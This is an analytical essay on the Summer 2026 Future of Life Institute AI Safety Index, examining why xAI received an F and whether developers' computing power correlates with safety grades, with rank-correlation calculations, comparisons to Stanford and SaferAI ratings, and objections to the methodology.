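For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators concern paperwork, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, and others concern results, such as benchmark scores and major safety incidents. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey.

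Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. The experts graded against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, so all nine could have done well.

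| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but a C fits the score.)

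xAI missed a D- by 0.05. It got a D for its safety framework and for sharing information, and a D- for risk assessment. It failed on current harms, on governance and on "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI.

One expert saw "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on whether Grok could automate AI research. The experts found some useful analysis of threats in the framework, but noted that xAI had no defined authority over releases and no body to audit or challenge decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They cited the sexualised images under current harms, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The institute listed recent progress at six companies, but none at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

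Some of the evidence on xAI was old. For dangerous-capability tests, the experts received a summary of the Grok 4.1 model card from November 2025, although xAI had published the Grok 4.20 card in April. The newer card's alignment audit might have helped xAI a little, or its worse hijacking result might have hurt xAI.

### Ratings from Stanford and SaferAI

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information that a developer could disclose. IBM scored 95, the average was about 41, and xAI tied for last with the image company Midjourney at 14.

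Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scores Grok 3, which xAI released without a model card, item by item. xAI received no points on the 20 items about training data. It earned a point for identifying who supplied its computing power, since it owned the cluster, but none for disclosing the amount, because it had said only that Grok 3 took ten times as much as earlier leading models.

A company can hide its training data and still test its models properly, so a score of 14 is weak evidence of danger. The index is more useful for judging whether richer companies are more transparent. Its top three companies were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which makes frontier models, while Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic scored in the middle. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency.

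SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, looked only at safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. xAI got 16%, just under the median of 18%.

xAI did better than most at identifying risks, and only xAI and Meta had published concrete accounts of how a disaster might unfold. But it scored 5% on risk treatment, which covers what a company will do to reduce a risk. That was the lowest of the 12. The score also predates June 2026, when xAI removed its numerical limits.

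Wealth did not guarantee a good framework here either. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18% and Nvidia got 16%, although they are among the richest companies in the world. G42, a much smaller company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework.

### Ranking developers by computing power

Computing power is the best measure of resources for comparing developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers were using in December 2025, on both owned and rented chips. The next table compares its central estimates with the developers' ranking in the Summer 2026 safety grades.

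| Developer | Computing used (H100 equivalents) | Computing rank | Grade rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n companies, the formula is:

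ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Σd² is the sum of the last column, which is 6. With five companies, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / 120 = 0.7

Without xAI, the other four keep their ranks and Σd² is still 6, but n(n² − 1) falls to 4 × 15 = 60:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / 60 = 0.4

xAI had the least computing power of the five developers and got the lowest grade, which strengthens the link between resources and grades in this group. Anyone who believes that richer developers are more careful could fairly cite this result.

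The correlation is fragile, though. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those would give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so chance alone would produce one that high about 12% of the time. With four companies, chance would produce a correlation of 0.4 or more about 38% of the time. Epoch AI's estimates of computing also overlap. Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. If it had more than OpenAI, the correlation falls to 0.6, and if it had less than Anthropic, the correlation rises to 0.9.

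The choice of year matters even more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has estimates for December 2024, which can be set beside the grades of July 2025:

| Developer | Computing used, December 2024 | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.76 |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 2.10 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 1.06 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 2.64 |
| xAI | 203,000 | 1.23 |

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) here is 0.1, with Σd² = 18, and ρ falls to −0.4 without xAI. Anthropic and xAI had practically the same computing power, yet Anthropic scored more than twice as high, so a difference in chips can't explain the gap. Anthropic was also two years older, which may have helped.

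The correlation changes again if the five developers are ranked by the chips that they or their parent companies owned at the end of 2025. Google then comes first, Meta second and xAI third, and ρ falls to between −0.5 and −0.6. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, before SpaceX bought xAI, it was the only major independent developer that owned most of the computing it used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Use is the better measure, because a rented chip can run a safety test as well as an owned one. Still, a correlation is weak evidence if its sign depends on which reasonable measure is chosen.

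*Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists the five as the developers that Epoch AI believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. The other four graded companies, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, would then fill the bottom four places in an unknown order. Depending on that order, ρ is between 0.67 and 0.90 for all nine companies, and between 0.69 and 0.93 without xAI.

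In the larger group, xAI weakens the pattern slightly, because Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades with less computing power. The correlation is strong enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But three of the four added companies are Chinese and the fourth is French, so they differ from the American ones in law and disclosure habits as well as in chips. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

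The grades count against the strict claim that every rich developer is careful. OpenAI probably had the most computing power in the world and got a C, and no developer got more than a C+. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a dangerous limit. They did so while their computing power was growing several times over.

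### xAI's grades as its resources grew

Following one company over time removes some of these problems, since its country and founder stay the same. The table shows xAI's results in the three most recent editions of the index.

| Edition | Score | Grade | Position | Computing used by xAI (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | 1.23 | D | 4th of 7 | 203,000 (December 2024) |
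| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | 1.17 | D | 4th of 8 | 615,000 (December 2025) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 0.65 | F | 7th of 9 | About 1,100,000 (mid-2026) |

xAI's computing power grew more than fivefold and its score nearly halved. The experts had not simply become harsher. Seven companies appear in both summer editions, and the other six all scored higher in 2026 than in 2025.

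The domain grades were more mixed. xAI's grade for risk assessment rose from an F to a D- because the company had begun to publish model cards. Its framework grade fell from a D+ to a D, and its grade for current harms fell from a D+ to an F after the image scandal. The institute had also added an indicator for major safety incidents to the current harms domain.

The steepest falls were in governance, from a C- to an F, and in information sharing, from a C+ to a D. Each letter covers a narrow band of scores, so these two domains must have lost between 2.0 and 3.7 points together. The overall score fell by 0.58, which means that xAI lost about 3.5 points across the six domains. More than half of the decline therefore reflects how xAI was run and what it told outsiders, while its published testing got slightly better.

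In October 2024, a month after the first Colossus cluster started up, SaferAI ranked xAI last of six companies, with a score of 0 out of 5, TIME reported. SaferAI has since changed its method, so that score can't be compared directly with the later 16%. But xAI had no framework in 2024, so publishing one was a real improvement.

This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that more money makes a developer more careful. But it doesn't show that money made xAI careless, because the company's owners and managers changed over the same period.

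### Other explanations for xAI's low grades

The race model predicts that a company will take little care while it is catching up. The three companies that failed, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, were all founded in 2023. But a young company has had less time to write policies and hire specialists, even if it isn't racing. Youth doesn't always mean a low grade, since Anthropic was only four years old when it ranked first in July 2025. xAI's late start may explain its low initial grade, but not why the grade fell as the company got older.

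Founder control is a plausible cause too, since several of Grok's failures followed Musk's own complaints or promotions. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta, through his voting power, but the company rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026 after it published a fuller framework and tested its models more. A dominant founder evidently doesn't prevent improvement, and the effect depends on what the founder wants.

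A social network makes failures more visible, which can affect the grade for current harms but has little to do with the other five grades. If the experts had given xAI 2.0 for current harms, enough for the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received, its overall score would have risen to 0.98 at most. That is a D-, still well below the score of Meta, which also has social networks.

xAI also didn't have to be lax on X. Common Sense Media found that the public account there had looser rules than the app. A careful company would have made the account's rules stricter, because more people see its replies.

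The last explanation is that xAI sold Grok as a chatbot with fewer restrictions. Branch writes in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that Musk invited users in February 2025 to share their "best unhinged" sexual posts made with Grok. Encouraging people to push a product's limits makes failures more likely, and a company with that image may regard each new filter as a loss. This explains the sexual content and the insults well, but not the missing paperwork, since a permissive chatbot can have a thorough model card and customers who like rude jokes probably wouldn't object to tests for biological weapons.

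These causes probably worked together. Musk founded the company late, chose its image and bought the network, so studying xAI alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Whether failures cost xAI anything

A company has more reason to be careful if being careless loses it customers. The US government is a good test of whether this happens, because it is a very large buyer with written safety rules for the AI it uses.

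According to Branch, more than 30 public interest groups warned the White House about Grok months before the image scandal. Federal agencies were still using it in early 2026, while California and several foreign governments investigated. Around that time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would enter the Defense Department's networks. He planned to put leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network". Branch argues that the government's own rules required it to suspend Grok until it had reviewed the risks.

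Branch works for Public Citizen, a campaign group, and the essay argues a case against xAI. It doesn't discuss whether agencies used a version with stricter settings. A chatbot that summarises documents for officials may also pose little of the risk that a public image tool does. But there is no dispute that xAI gained government business despite the scandal.

Anthropic, by contrast, lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. It was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute contrasts this with xAI's commitment to military AI "without ideological constraints". The two cases show that the Pentagon was more bothered by a supplier's restrictions than by its scandals, but they don't prove that buyers punish safety work, because limits on military use differ from safety testing.

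Other costs were small compared with xAI's funds. SpaceX's whole reserve for legal complaints was less than 1% of what it raised from its stock listing a month later. Courts and regulators could still impose much larger costs, but had not done so by early December 2026.

### Law and business customers in 2026

Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the poor grades of late 2025 on a lack of regulation, which he said lets competition override safety. xAI's behaviour partly supports this view. The company published its frameworks and first model card close to legal deadlines, and its better grade for risk assessment depends on such cards.

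The law seems to have done more to make companies produce documents than to improve their content. xAI's June framework had no numerical limits, and the Future of Life Institute noticed similar gaps at other companies that updated their frameworks as deadlines approached. Mistral, which is based in the European Union, came last. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits, which could do more than another self-written report if regulators enforce the law.

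Business customers might also push a developer to be more open. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those selling to consumers, probably because a bank or hospital asks detailed questions before signing a contract and someone downloading a chatbot doesn't.

xAI moved towards such customers in 2026, when SpaceX bought Cursor and Grok became a tool for coding and office work. Its longer model cards advertised the models' performance but left out the hijacking rate, a figure that a business giving Grok access to its files would badly need. So far, business customers seem to have changed how xAI advertises more than how it reports on safety. The Summer 2026 grades can't settle the matter, because the institute stopped collecting evidence before xAI published its cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

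### Objections to the grades

The institute that runs the index is not neutral. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one of the index's indicators rewards companies for endorsing a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute also chose the panel of seven experts. Most are university researchers, but Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and others have warned publicly about extinction.

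A general dislike of AI companies would lower all nine scores without changing their order. The institute's views probably matter most in the existential safety domain, where the experts judged whether each company had a credible plan for controlling machines that don't yet exist. xAI would still be seventh without that domain. It got an F in it, which means an average below 0.7, so its score over the other five domains would be between 0.64 and 0.78. Z.ai and Alibaba would both be above 0.9, and DeepSeek would be below 0.6.

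The experts also criticised companies with better grades, faulting Anthropic for its military work and its retreat from its pause pledge. One accused developers in general of "safety-washing". SaferAI's low score for xAI's framework gives some support to the institute's assessment of xAI, but less than a fully independent study would, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence in its own framework grades.

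xAI's failure to answer the survey is a better objection. It had answered both surveys in 2025, and its score dropped sharply when it stopped. The five companies that answered in 2026 are also the five with the highest scores. Sixteen of the 35 questions were about policies for whistleblowers, which make up three of the four governance indicators. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish such a policy, so the survey is the main way for anyone else to earn credit. xAI's silence may therefore explain much of its fall from a C- to an F in governance.

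Not answering the survey can't fully explain xAI's grade. Alibaba didn't answer either and still did better, and the experts didn't need a survey to learn about the sexualised images. Answering would have taken a few days of somebody's time. A company with good policies that wanted credit for them would normally have sent them in, although a new owner preparing for a stock listing may have told staff to say as little as possible.

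The most serious objection is that the grades measure disclosure more than safety. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones, and that it must assume official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a company writes an impressive framework and then ignores it.

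Grok 4.3 did better on average than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, but in the index Google DeepMind came third and xAI seventh. Anyone who used the grades to rank how dangerous the models are would therefore have put these two in the wrong order, at least for the risks that the benchmarks cover.

The grades are better evidence about caution, but they would still understate xAI's caution if it had a large safety programme that it never mentioned. Former employees' accounts of a tiny safety team make that unlikely for 2025, but there is less evidence about 2026.
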